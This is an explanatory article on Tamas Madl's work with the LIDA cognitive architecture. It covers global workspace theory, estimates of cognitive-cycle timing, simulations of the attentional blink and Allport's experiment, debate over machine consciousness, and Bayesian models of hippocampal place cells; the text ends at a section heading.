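# Tamas Madl's work on LIDA, global workspace models of consciousness and machine moral decisions

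## Who is Tamas Madl, and how does LIDA work?

Tamas Madl is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) in Vienna. Much of his work concerns LIDA, a cognitive architecture, or computer model of how the parts of a mind (perception, memory, attention, action) work together. The computer scientist Stan Franklin developed LIDA with his group at the University of Memphis.

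Madl took a degree in computing at the University of Central Lancashire in 2009, then a master's in cognitive science at the University of Vienna. He spent the summer of 2010 with Franklin's group. His master's thesis, *Tuning and Verifying a Psychologically Plausible Cognitive Architecture* (2011), set LIDA's internal timings from brain data and compared three LIDA programs with human subjects. Robert Trappl, the head of OFAI, supervised it, and Franklin helped from Memphis. Madl completed a doctorate on spatial memory at the University of Manchester in 2016. His doctoral work was part of OFAI's project *Spatial Memory and Navigation Ability in a Physically Embodied Cognitive Architecture*, which the Austrian Science Fund financed from 2013 to 2017. He also worked for some years on applied machine learning at McKinsey and Amazon Web Services, often on finding medically useful information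 in large amounts of unstructured data. At OFAI he now studies how conversations with AI affect people's reasoning.

### Global workspace theory

LIDA's central mechanism comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. Baars describes the nervous system as many specialised processes that run in parallel, nearly all of them unconscious. He compares the mind to a theatre in which immediate memory is the stage and attention is a spotlight. Only what is in the spotlight is conscious. The specialised processes are the audience, sitting in the dark, and all of them can see what is lit.

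The comparison implies a purpose for consciousness. A process that detects the smell of smoke has no direct connection to the processes that remember the oven, plan a route to the kitchen or shout a warning. If the smell gets the spotlight, it reaches all of them at once. According to the theory, consciousness lets otherwise separate processes coordinate by giving them access to the same information. It also lets several kinds of memory learn from one event, which is why the broadcast has to be global.

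Global workspace theory proposes that the person also experiences the winning content. LIDA uses the theory's mechanism but leaves that proposal aside. Its designers use the term "functional consciousness" to mean that information is available throughout a system, without claiming that the system has experiences. In the Memphis dissertation *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, Kugele (2023) likens this to what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. So when LIDA's designers write that an agent became conscious of a green light, they mean that a data structure won a competition and was broadcast to the other modules.

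### From a Navy job broker to a model of mind

Stan Franklin (1931–2023) was a mathematician, computer scientist and cognitive scientist. Graesser, Kugele and Strain name him in *Academic World of Stan Franklin* as the principal developer of LIDA and its predecessor IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent.

IDA did the job of a US Navy detailer, who negotiates a sailor's next posting by telephone or email at the end of a tour of duty. It read sailors' emails in ordinary English, queried the Navy's databases of personnel and vacancies, and chose jobs to offer based on the Navy's needs, its policies and the sailor's preferences. The Navy tested and accepted the program. But Franklin's group had built all of IDA's knowledge by hand, and IDA did not learn from its work. The group added learning in LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent, and later changed "Distribution" to "Decision".

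The aim had grown by then, and LIDA is meant to cover everything between a stimulus and a response. Most cognitive models cover one function, such as memory or attention, and it is often hard to say how two such models fit together. Franklin defined a mind as the control structure of an autonomous agent, human, animal or artificial, and held that such an agent must repeatedly decide what to do next. In *The Mind According to LIDA*, he calls the model a "cognitive prosthesis", an aid to thinking about thinking. Its modules describe the mind and are not claimed to match divisions of the brain.

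### One cycle, from a glass of water to a drink

LIDA's basic unit is the cognitive cycle, in which an agent perceives and understands its situation and selects an action, all within a fraction of a second. Cycles overlap, and slower activities such as planning take many of them. In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (2016), Franklin, Madl and colleagues mention a thirsty agent that reaches for a glass of water on a table. LIDA's modules produce that action as follows.

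Light from the glass and signals from inside the body arrive in sensory memory, which holds them for tens of milliseconds. Simple detectors there respond to edges, shine and a shortage of fluid in the body.

The detectors pass activation to perceptual associative memory (PAM), a network of nodes for objects, events, concepts and feelings. Links between nodes represent relations such as category membership or causation. Each node has a base-level activation, which measures its past usefulness, and a current activation, which measures its relevance to the present situation. The edges and the shine activate the node for a glass, and the fluid signal activates the node for thirst. Once a node's total activation passes a threshold, a copy of it enters the workspace.

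Everything in the workspace is preconscious, meaning that it may become conscious but has not done so yet. The main component here is the current situational model, the agent's running picture of what is going on around it and inside it. The copies of "glass" and "thirst" now cue the long-term memories:

- Spatial memory can return where the table stands.
- Transient episodic memory, whose traces fade within hours or a day, can return the event of someone filling the glass.
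- Declarative memory, which holds lasting events and facts, can return the fact that water relieves thirst.

Whatever comes back can cue the memories again. Meanwhile, small, special-purpose pieces of running code called structure-building codelets scan the model, each adding one type of structure. One might link the glass to the action of grasping. Another might draw a causal link between two events, using a queue that stores roughly the last three seconds of conscious contents.

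By now the model holds far more than the glass, including the table, a conversation next door and perhaps a plan for the afternoon. Attention codelets select from this content. Each looks for one kind of content and, when it finds some, forms a coalition, which consists of the codelet and the content it proposes. A coalition's activation depends on how active the content is, the codelet's own base-level activation, how well the content matches what the codelet looks for, and how recently a very strong coalition won, since such a win weakens all attention codelets for a while.

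The coalitions compete in the global workspace, and the one with the highest activation wins. LIDA has no central clock to time these contests, so Franklin's group experimented with four triggers. A contest starts when one coalition passes a threshold, when all the coalitions together pass a collective threshold, when no new coalition has arrived for some time, or when too long has passed since the last broadcast. Because of the last trigger, something becomes conscious even when little is happening. If the thirst and the glass beat the conversation next door, their content goes out to nearly every module, which is called the conscious broadcast.

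Procedural memory is the main recipient of the broadcast. It stores schemes, each with a context, an action, an expected result and an estimate of how reliably the action produces that result. A scheme for drinking what is within reach matches the broadcast, so procedural memory copies it and fills in the details, such as which glass and which table. Other schemes may match too, and the action selection module picks one behaviour from the candidates. It uses an extended form of the behaviour net, an algorithm by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. In that network, each behaviour strengthens the behaviours it would make possible and those that would make it possible, and inhibits any that would undo its preconditions.

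Once action selection has chosen reaching for the glass, LIDA has to work out how to move the arm. Sensory motor memory supplies a template for the movement and fills in the values from fresh sensory data. The last module, motor plan execution, sends the commands and corrects them during the movement, using data that come directly from sensory memory and never become conscious. Action selection also creates an expectation codelet, which monitors the outcome.

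Only the broadcast and the choice of action happen strictly one at a time. All other processes run whenever their own conditions hold.

The agent in this example is functionally conscious of its thirst and of the glass, but not of choosing its action. LIDA's designers call this consciously mediated action selection and think it covers, for example, almost all everyday speech. Deliberate choice, or volitional decision making, takes many cycles. Codelets fill roles that William James described in 1890. A proposer brings an option to consciousness, such as having a beer, and a timer starts. If the timer runs out, the option becomes a goal. An objector stops the timer, for example on the grounds that it is too early to drink. A supporter restarts it, and a new proposer can start a timer for a rival option. To prevent endless deliberation, the design weakens a proposer each time it reaches consciousness,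 shortens the timer at each restart, and allows a monitoring process to choose an alternative.

The last two modes are faster. In an alarm, the action bypasses the broadcast, as when a driver brakes before consciously seeing the car that swerved in front. In automatised selection, each step triggers the next, as in walking along an empty pavement.

### Feelings, appraisal and emotion

LIDA has no separate drives, so feelings supply all the motivation, including the motivation to reach for water. Each feeling is a node in PAM with a valence that is always positive or always negative, so distress at a lack of oxygen and relief at taking a breath are separate nodes. A feeling's arousal can vary, and the node's current activation measures it. A slightly thirsty agent and a parched one have the same thirst node at different levels of activation.

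Feelings are nodes like any others, so their activation affects every process that depends on activation. A strong thirst helps cue memories of earlier thirst, strengthens the coalition that contains it, and adds activation to any scheme with thirst in its context. This is more flexible than a fixed rule about when to drink what, because the agent can learn many ways to satisfy the same feeling.

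Emotions, in LIDA's vocabulary, are feelings with cognitive content: fear of an approaching truck, shame at a remark. They arise through appraisal, the evaluation of an event by its meaning for the agent. Suppose a colleague picks up the glass first. An appraisal codelet, which is a kind of structure-building codelet, would assess the event on four variables from the psychologist Klaus Scherer:

- relevance (the event is unexpected and touches a current goal)
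- implications (the drink is gone)
- coping potential (there may be a tap nearby)
- normative significance (taking someone else's glass breaks a social standard)

The codelet then attaches an emotion node, such as one for annoyance, to the representation of the event. If the result wins the competition to be broadcast, it can influence the next action, which changes the situation and leads to a new appraisal.

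Many computational models of emotion calculate intensity with a formula, such as the value of a goal multiplied by the probability of reaching it. In LIDA, intensity would depend on the activations of the whole structure that represents the event. LIDA's designers think this is more psychologically plausible, but concede that it is speculation until someone runs it. Kugele describes a later refinement that separates liking from wanting. Valence represents the immediate response to eating ice cream, while incentive salience represents the pull towards ice cream that the agent has learned from earlier occasions.

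### What each broadcast teaches

Every memory that receives a broadcast can learn from it, either by adding a new representation or by strengthening an old one. Perceptual learning adds nodes and links to PAM, for example for an unfamiliar type of glass, and raises the base-level activation of the nodes in the broadcast. Episodic learning stores the event, including feelings, in transient episodic memory. Events that have not faded by the next offline period (REM sleep in humans) pass into declarative memory.

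Attentional learning strengthens the codelet whose coalition won. If the winner was the general-purpose default codelet, LIDA also creates a new codelet that specialises in the content just broadcast. Procedural learning strengthens a scheme after a result with positive feelings and weakens it after one with negative feelings. It can also create a variant of a scheme by adding or removing an item in the context or the result, while keeping the original. More arousal increases learning up to a point, beyond which it interferes.

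LIDA thus learns very readily, and whatever later broadcasts fail to reinforce decays. The conscious learning hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that no significant learning occurs without consciousness. Experiments with subliminal stimuli seem to contradict it. Franklin and colleagues reply that those effects are mere priming, too narrow and too brief to be significant, and that people in studies of implicit learning are conscious while they learn. Neither reply is decisive. The first excludes those effects without saying how large an effect would have to be to count. The second shows that the subjects were conscious at the time, but the hypothesis requires them to have been conscious of what they learned.

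### What existed as software

All of this describes the conceptual model. The computational model is a good deal smaller. Its core is the LIDA Framework, a Java program with default versions of many modules, which lets a developer specify a simple agent largely through configuration files. Franklin and colleagues recorded how far each part had got by 2016:

| State in 2016 | Parts of LIDA |
|---|---|
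| Complete in the Framework | Workspace, queue of conscious contents, transient episodic memory, declarative memory, global workspace, procedural memory, action selection |
| Partial in the Framework | Sensory memory, PAM, structure-building codelets, attention codelets, sensory motor memory, motor plan execution, learning |
| Partial, and only in individual agents | Spatial memory, robot interface, moral decision making |
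| No software | Emotions and appraisal, alarms, volitional decision making |

Automatised action selection was also purely conceptual, and LIDA had no model of language. Some of the gaps existed because the group had not yet rebuilt all of IDA's features for LIDA. IDA had working versions of every mode of decision making described above.

The gap affects how much credit the model deserves. LIDA's designers say that using emotion as a flexible motivator is one of the main features that set it apart from older architectures such as ACT-R and Soar. But Soar already had a running model of emotion based on appraisal, while LIDA's existed only on paper, and ACT-R had been used in simulations for about thirty years. LIDA's account of emotion may well be right, but as of 2016 no program existed whose behaviour could have shown it to be wrong. Madl was fairly careful about his claims from the start.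 He concentrated on the computational model, called the biological plausibility of some parts of his programs doubtful, and claimed only psychological plausibility for them.

The Framework also faced a technical obstacle because it stores knowledge as graphs of nodes and links. LIDA has to compare graphs constantly, and each comparison is slow. Graphs also combine badly with deep neural networks, whose outputs are vectors, or long lists of numbers. The group therefore began work on a version that represents knowledge as vectors.

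### LIDA since Franklin's death

Franklin retired in December 2013, according to the University of Memphis, but kept working on LIDA. One of his last papers (Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues, 2022, in *Embodied Intelligence*) addressed a related gap with a design for a module that selects several automatised actions in parallel, so that an agent can walk or drive while it attends to something else. The design was again conceptual, with code and tests left for later.

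Kugele finished his dissertation in May 2023, a few months after Franklin died. It implemented more of LIDA in software, with neural networks for perception, one agent that learned which of several gambling machines paid best, and another that rotated shapes in mental imagery. Kugele also revised a principle from the 2016 tutorial, which had ruled out amodal symbols, meaning symbols not tied to any of the senses. He argued that a mind needs them alongside sensory representations, for instance to keep track of a particular wheel after someone has taken it off the bicycle.

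*Papers*, the publication list of Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG), has three entries for 2023 and none for any later year. Two of the three are on agents that describe their own conscious contents, and the other is on the self. Madl's last entries on the list are from 2018. The list covers only the Memphis group, so it doesn't show what researchers elsewhere have done with the model since.

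## Can LIDA reproduce the timing and limits of human conscious perception?

The example of the thirsty agent shows the order of the phases in LIDA's cycle, from light reflecting off the glass to the arm reaching for it, but not how long each phase takes. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011), Madl's first research, estimated these durations in the human brain and used them in two LIDA programs. A year later, Madl and Franklin described a third program, which models a well-known lapse of attention. If LIDA describes human cognition, programs built on it should take about as long as people do and miss the same things.

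### How long one cycle takes

Madl and colleagues divide the cycle into perception, understanding (which ends with the conscious broadcast) and action selection. They estimate the timing of these phases from studies using methods with millisecond (ms) resolution. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields. Electrodes inside the skull, which some epilepsy patients have, give more exact recordings. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) briefly disrupts a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse. The estimates exclude studies that rely only on functional MRI, because the blood oxygen changes it measures are far too slow.

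Madl and his colleagues settled on 80–100 ms for perception. Liu's group could tell from electrodes in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, what category of object a patient was looking at as early as 100 ms after it appeared. EEG studies found object information in a wave at 90–115 ms. TMS pulses impaired vision most when they came 80–100 ms after the stimulus, and had little effect after that.

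Dating the broadcast requires a decision about what would count as one. Unconscious processing of an image stays mostly in visual areas, so Madl and colleagues took the broadcast to begin when other areas, such as the prefrontal areas involved in choosing actions, become highly active. Several experiments compared stimuli that people saw with stimuli that a mask, shown immediately afterwards, kept from awareness. Recordings from inside the skull placed conscious processing at 200–300 ms, and EEG placed its start at 270 ms. An MEG study of a faint grating gave 240 ms. In binocular rivalry, where each eye gets a different picture and awareness switches between them, the figure was 260–380 ms. Later activity presumably belongs to choosing an action, so they used only the earliest time from each study. The smallest and largest of these became the range, 200–280 ms. (The largest one they list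 is actually 270 ms, and a later passage of the paper gives the range as 200–270.)

The figure for action selection comes mostly from subtraction. Bauer's group measured an average reaction time of 279.1 ms in a simple task and found strong high-frequency activity between 200 and 250 ms. Madl and colleagues equate the start of that activity with the broadcast:

279.1 ms − 200 ms (broadcast) − 20 ms (movement) ≈ 60 ms

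The 20 ms is the time a signal takes to get from the motor cortex to the hand. Similar subtractions gave 80 ms for deciding whether a picture contained a face and about 100 ms for responding to pictures of animals or vehicles. In an eye-movement experiment, changing a plan took 107 ms. The resulting range is 60–110 ms, with an estimate of 20 ms excluded as an outlier. These results depend heavily on when timing is assumed to start. If the broadcast in Bauer's experiment came at 250 ms, action selection took only 9 ms.

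Adding 60–110 ms to 200–280 ms gives 260–390 ms for a whole cycle with simple stimuli and, in most cases, no recall from memory. Madl and colleagues call these figures working estimates and compare them with two older models, the ACT-R architecture and the Model Human Processor. Card, Moran and Newell designed the latter to calculate how long a person needs for a task.

| Model | Perception | Stimulus to chosen action | Movement |
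|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA | 80–100 ms | 260–390 ms | about 20 ms, outside the cycle |
| ACT-R | 85 ms | 185 ms | 50 ms |
| Model Human Processor | 100 ms (50–200) | 170 ms (75–370) | 70 ms (30–100) |

The models agree on perception. They differ on what comes next, because LIDA makes the choice of action wait for a broadcast.

### One conscious content per theta wave

Madl and colleagues also propose what a broadcast consists of in the brain. Neurons that represent the same object tend to fire in step at 30–150 cycles per second (the gamma band). A slower rhythm of 4–7 cycles per second (theta) seems to govern when such groups form across distant regions and when they dissolve. On this proposal, a content is conscious while its gamma activity is synchronised on a large scale, and that moment of consciousness ends when the synchrony is lost.

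Each theta wave can hold one conscious content and lasts roughly 140–250 ms, which limits how fast these contents can follow one another. A full cycle can take longer than one wave because cycles overlap. The LIDA programs don't test any of this because they use timers instead of brain rhythms. Madl concedes in his thesis that computer modelling cannot prove the theta-gamma hypothesis.

### The reaction-time agent

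The simpler of the two 2011 programs lives in a world with one light and one button. It has to press the button as soon as the light turns green. Its main settings, in simulated milliseconds, control how often each process runs:

- sampling the environment: every 20 ms
- detecting features: every 30 ms
- running attention codelets: every 200 ms
- forcing a broadcast if none has occurred: after 200 ms
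- retrieving and selecting an action: every 110 ms

Over 30 trials the agent took an average of 283 ms. Madl and colleagues estimated that humans take 200 ms after subtracting movement time, so the agent was about 40% slower.

The 283 ms is closer to a fit than to a prediction. Madl and colleagues built the agent mainly to adjust these settings so that LIDA's cycle would run at a speed comparable to the human one. They took the 200 and 110 ms from the ranges above, some of which were derived from reaction times by subtraction, and the agent adds the stages back together. The task also leaves most of LIDA unused, since only one coalition ever reaches the global workspace and only one action is ever applicable.

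Madl and colleagues attribute LIDA's slower simple reactions mainly to expectation. People who know that a signal is coming prepare the response in advance, which LIDA could not yet do. Preparation can shorten the choice of action, but it isn't clear that it can make the broadcast happen earlier. Young adults respond within 190–220 ms, including movement. If the broadcast comes at 200 ms and movement takes 20 ms, even a 220 ms response leaves no time for choosing an action. So either the broadcast can come earlier than the model allows, or people often start to press the button before they are conscious of the light. LIDA could accommodate the second possibility, since its alarms bypass the broadcast, but then simple reactions would be a poor test of the conscious cycle. Choices between two options take people 356–400 ms, which fits the model much better.

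### Are conscious moments separate?

The second program deals with the older question of whether consciousness is discrete or continuous. The psychologist Stroud proposed in the 1950s that it consists of separate moments, like the frames of a film. In his account, no two moments share any content, and the order of events within a moment is lost. A rival view holds that the moment is a window that slides continuously over incoming information.

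Allport tested the two views in 1968 with a horizontal line on an oscilloscope screen. The line jumped upwards through 12 positions, the screen went blank for an equal time, and the sequence began again. Twelve subjects controlled the speed. At low speeds they saw one line jumping, at higher speeds several lines moving together, and above some speed a stationary block of 12 flickering lines. Allport recorded the length of the whole sequence at which the movement disappeared, once while subjects increased the speed from a low setting and once while they reduced it from a high one.

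If moments are strictly separate, the movement should disappear at two sequence lengths, one twice the other. At the shorter length, every moment takes in a complete sequence. At the longer length, moments that contain all the lines alternate with moments that contain none. Subjects speeding up the sequence should therefore stop at the longer length, and subjects slowing it down should stop at the shorter. If moments are a sliding window, the movement should disappear at only one length. Allport also ran a version in which the lines filled the screen, with no blank.

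| Display | People, speeding up | People, slowing down | LIDA agent, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half screen, with blank | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms | 96 ms |
| Full screen, no blank | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms | 84 ms |

Stroud's view predicts a gap of nearly 50 ms for the half screen. The gap was 14 ms, which counts strongly against it.

LIDA also has discrete moments, but their contents can overlap. A percept stays conscious into the next moment if it is recent enough or holds attention. Madl and colleagues compare this to an old phosphor screen, where traces of the previous image remain under the new one. Full and empty moments therefore don't alternate, and the agent finds only one length at which the movement stops.

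The averages are close, but the agent does not reproduce everything in the human data. The difference between the two directions in people's results appears to be significant, although Madl and colleagues say it is not. A rough two-sample t-test on their means and standard deviations gives about 2.3 for the half screen and 3.6 for the full screen, and with twelve subjects the usual threshold for significance is about 2.1. People may anticipate a change and report it slightly early, which would produce a gap in this direction, but the agent shows no gap. It is also unclear why the agent's threshold is 96 ms when its attention codelets run every 200 ms, and the paper does not derive one number from the other.

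The result also does not favour LIDA over the sliding window, because both views predict one threshold if discrete moments can share contents. The experiment shows that LIDA's version of discreteness is consistent with the evidence that refuted Stroud's, but it is not evidence that moments are discrete.

### The attentional blink

When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures, they often miss the second if it comes 200–500 ms after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. But they usually catch the second target if it comes only about 100 ms after the first. The brain processes a missed target normally for at least the first 150 ms, so the failure must come after perception. That makes the blink a good test for a model in which perceived contents still have to compete for consciousness.

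*A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink* (Madl and Franklin, 2012) explains the attentional blink by the rule that a strong winning coalition temporarily weakens all attention codelets. Madl and Franklin based the rule on the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that releases norepinephrine across much of the brain. Its neurons fire strongly when an important target appears, which helps the brain process the target, and then go quiet. In LIDA, the strength of every new coalition rises and falls in the same way, following a curve they derived from recordings of a monkey's neuron.

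The agent sees a picture every 107 ms. One attention codelet looks for vehicles, the targets, and another for faces, the distractors. Suppose that one face separates two vehicles:

1. The first vehicle raises the activation of the attention codelets, and its coalition wins.
2. The face arrives while activation is still high, so the distractor coalition starts out strong.
3. The second vehicle arrives at 213 ms, when activation has dropped, and forms a weak coalition.
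4. Another face joins the distractor coalition, which wins the next broadcast.

The agent therefore reports a distractor. If the second vehicle directly follows the first, it arrives before activation drops and joins the same coalition, so both become conscious. At 320 ms, activation has only partly recovered, and random noise in the model often determines which coalition wins. By 427 ms, activation has recovered.

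The human data came from an experiment by Potter's group, in which 24 people did 72 trials each. In each trial they saw eight photographs, two of which belonged to a category such as birds or dinner food, and then named both objects. The agent had an easier task. It only had to tell cars and airplanes from faces and press a button, and Madl had written the instructions into it in advance. Madl and Franklin plot the accuracies of people and agent at 107, 213 and 427 ms in neighbouring charts, and Madl calls the accuracies comparable, but they report no statistical measure of fit. With only three points, many models in which accuracy falls and then recovers would look similar.

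Still, the blink simulation is the closest the three programs come to a prediction. The timing of its drop in activation comes from a monkey neuron, not from human errors, and its other settings come from the earlier agents. But it isn't a clean prediction, because Nieuwenhuis's group had already proposed in 2005 that the locus coeruleus causes the blink. The 2011 paper had also used the blink, which is worst at about 225 ms, to support its estimate of when the broadcast happens. Because that estimate is built into the model, the timing of the blink isn't fully independent evidence for the model.

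Madl and Franklin also explain several related effects, but without simulating them. The attentional blink is smaller when people listen to irrelevant music or think about their holiday. In monkeys that are less focused on a task, the locus coeruleus has a higher resting activity and responds less sharply to targets, so the drop after a target would be smaller. An emotionally arousing second target is easier to report, which LIDA would explain by adding an emotion node to its coalition. People often confuse the order of two adjacent targets, which LIDA would explain by the lack of information about order in coalitions.

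The weakest of these explanations concerns people who show little or no blink when they have to report every picture. Madl and Franklin suppose that a different attention codelet would put all the pictures into one coalition. They accept that the workspace has a limited capacity and that the agent might forget the first pictures of a long sequence, but they had not yet quantified the limit. Without that number, the model can't predict how long a sequence people should be able to report.

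They argue that no other model explained all these effects in detail, and that LIDA's account comes from a general model of the mind. The comparison is generous to LIDA because it credits explanations that no one had tested in a program. Rival models also reproduced the basic effect by quite different means. In one built on ACT-R, a rule protects the first target from interference while the mind stores it. Petersen's *A TVA-based model of the Attentional Blink* attributes the blink to slower processing of the second target and fits data from individual participants, which is a much stricter test than fitting three averages.

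Madl and colleagues wanted LIDA to reproduce many different experiments with one fixed set of parameters, and then to predict the results of new ones. Simulating three tasks with largely the same settings is a reasonable start on the first goal. Work on the second had not begun, because all three programs reproduced experiments whose results were already known.

### What later brain research adds

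VanRullen (2016), in *Perceptual Cycles*, reviews evidence that perception fluctuates with brain rhythms. In ten EEG datasets from VanRullen's laboratory, the outcome of a trial depended on the phase of the rhythm just before the stimulus, most clearly at about 7 and 11 cycles per second. The slower rhythm may reflect attention and the faster one sensory processing. The 7-cycle rhythm fits LIDA because it lies at the top of the theta band. But VanRullen rejects the idea that a single rhythm samples all of experience at once, whereas LIDA has only one sequence of broadcasts.

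The faster rhythm, at around 10 cycles per second, might also explain Allport's result. People with a slower version of this rhythm are more likely to see two flashes as one. One wave lasts about 100 ms, which is close to Allport's thresholds, while a theta wave lasts 140 ms or more. If this explanation is right, Allport measured a limit of vision, and his experiment has little to do with how long a conscious broadcast lasts.

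In *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles*, van Es, Higgins and colleagues (2025) analysed MEG recordings of people at rest. They found 12 recurring states of brain-wide activity that tend to follow one another in a circular order over 300–1,000 ms. According to the University of Oxford, the sample included more than 800 people, and people with stronger cycles react faster. The range overlaps with the 260–390 ms of LIDA's cognitive cycle, but this is not direct support for LIDA, because its cycle runs from a stimulus to an action and these cycles occur without any task. They also have no regular period, and their order is loose. On a scale where 1 means that every transition goes the same way round, the average in the first dataset was 0.066.

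The most demanding evidence concerns the broadcast itself and comes from *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which used predictions and pass marks that proponents of both theories had agreed in advance. Global neuronal workspace theory places Baars's workspace in particular brain networks, especially in the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

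Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3–0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Prefrontal activity did distinguish faces from objects at roughly 0.2–0.4 seconds. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, and the region carried little information about which way a face was turned. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing second burst, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory also failed a central prediction, that activity at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Workspace proponents have published their own reading of the data, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride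 and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice.

The early prefrontal signal is compatible with LIDA's 200–280 ms, but the other results fit the model less well. A LIDA agent that looked at a face for 1.5 seconds, with nothing else competing, would broadcast it several times, so one might expect the prefrontal activity to recur. Instead, it faded after the onset. The evidence on synchrony is mixed. The planned measure, which compares the phases of brain waves, did not support the predicted link between prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects. Another measure, based on the strength of the waves, did find a link within the predicted period.

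LIDA's designers could reply that their modules need not match regions of the brain. That is a fair defence of the architecture, but Madl and colleagues relied partly on prefrontal activity to estimate when the broadcast occurs, so they can't dismiss such activity as irrelevant when it conflicts with LIDA.

### Does a working workspace show consciousness?

Baars and Franklin titled a 2009 paper *Consciousness is computational: The LIDA model of global workspace theory*. The argument for that claim is that if being conscious of something consists in making it available to many specialised processes at once, then a program that does this has what matters for consciousness, whatever its hardware. The attentional blink agent adds a little support. Its task doesn't require it to miss the second target, but it does so because contents compete for a single broadcast, and people seem to fail in a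 similar way. Sharing this weakness with people is better evidence of a shared mechanism than succeeding at the same task would be, since many designs could succeed.

Several models without a global workspace also reproduce the attentional blink, so matching human behaviour does not identify the mechanism behind it. Even a perfect match would not show that the agent has experiences. The reaction-time agent broadcasts the colour of one light to a module that can press one button. If a global broadcast is enough for experience, this program has experiences. Anyone who finds that absurd must say what else is needed, such as a richer set of processes to receive the broadcast, a body or a self. Accepting it means relying on the theory, because the agent would behave the same way if it experienced nothing.

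Other theories deny that a broadcast is enough for consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical system, so running the right program would not by itself make a computer conscious. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* describes biological theories as equating consciousness with particular brain states, such as gamma activity or long-distance synchrony, and LIDA's timers have neither. The theta-gamma hypothesis raises a similar problem within LIDA. Software can replace synchrony if it is only the brain's way of broadcasting, but LIDA would lack anything else that synchrony contributes to experience.

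Franklin's group knew that this question was open. CCRG lists a 2008 paper by Franklin, Baars and Ramamurthy called *A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?*, and the 2011 paper claims only functional consciousness for its agents. In the functional sense, "consciousness is computational" is plausible, and LIDA shows how part of the computation might work. As a claim about experience, it also assumes that global availability is all there is to being conscious. None of Madl's three programs could test that assumption, and Ferrante and colleagues concede that even their experiment tests the theories' proposals about the brain, not the computational idea behind the workspace.

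## How does Madl's model explain memory for places in brains and robots?

Madl's first three LIDA programs only had to watch for something and respond, but an agent that moves around also has to keep track of its location. Madl's doctoral research was about how brains do this and how a LIDA agent could do the same.

An agent can track its position by path integration, which means starting from a known point and adding up its own movements. Every estimate of speed or direction is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate. Someone who overestimates each step by 2 cm is off by 2 m after 100 steps. The agent therefore has to correct its estimate using walls and landmarks, but it also judges their distance imperfectly. Madl wanted to know how the brain combines these unreliable sources.

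### Place cells and the weighted average

In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a brain structure that is also important for memory of events, that fire strongly only when the animal is in a particular spot. These neurons are called place cells, and the area in which one fires is its place field. Cells in neighbouring regions could supply place cells with the necessary information. Grid cells fire at many points in a regular triangular pattern and seem to carry out path integration, while border cells fire near the edges of an environment.

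Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Integration of Information in Hippocampal Place Cells*, proposed that some place cells combine these inputs approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. If errors follow a bell curve, it amounts to a weighted average. The weight of each estimate x is its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation σ:

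best estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a rat's movements suggest that it is 100 cm along a track, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and a landmark suggests 120 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The precisions are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the landmark gets 80% of the weight:

0.2 × 100 cm + 0.8 × 120 cm = 116 cm

The combined standard deviation is about 8.9 cm, which is better than either source alone.

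Rats can't report how uncertain they are, so testing the proposal also required assuming that a place field is larger when the rat is less certain of its location, and that uncertainty about the distance to an object grows in proportion to that distance. Place fields should then be small near walls and objects and large far from them. If only the two end walls are counted, a field in the middle of a 254 cm track should be about 4.5 times as long as one 20 cm from an end.

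### How well the model fits rat recordings

Madl and colleagues compared these predictions with three sets of recordings that other laboratories had made:

| Setting | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight track, 254 × 10 cm | 10 | 85% of field sizes fell between the model's upper and lower limits |
| Circular track with eight objects and a barrier | 2 | The model explained 22% and 20% of the variation in field size |
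| Four boxes of different sizes and shapes | 6 | The model explained 60% of the variation in firing across a box it had not been fitted to |

The first result is weaker than it looks because a field can easily fall within the range. The upper limit is for a rat running down the middle of the track. The lower limit is for a rat very close to a side wall, and it approaches zero as the rat's path approaches the wall.

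On the circular track, fields tended to be smaller near objects, but the model explained only about a fifth of the variation. A version in which cells could ignore some objects explained 66% and 60%, but it had nine more parameters, all fitted to the same data.

The boxes provide the best evidence because Madl and his co-authors set the parameters using two rectangular boxes and then predicted the fields in a large square one. The predictions explained 60% of the variation, which is a good result given that even bell curves fitted directly to the square-box data explained only 68%. But they had first discarded 12 of the 28 fields for being asymmetric, so the result only applies to fields that already had the shape the model assumes.

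The three tests also don't address the original problem of combining movement with landmarks. The fits treated the contribution of path integration as negligible, partly because the electrodes on the two tracks were in a part of the hippocampus that receives few signals from grid cells. The recordings therefore bear only on how place cells combine several boundaries or landmarks.

### Do place cells really calculate probabilities?

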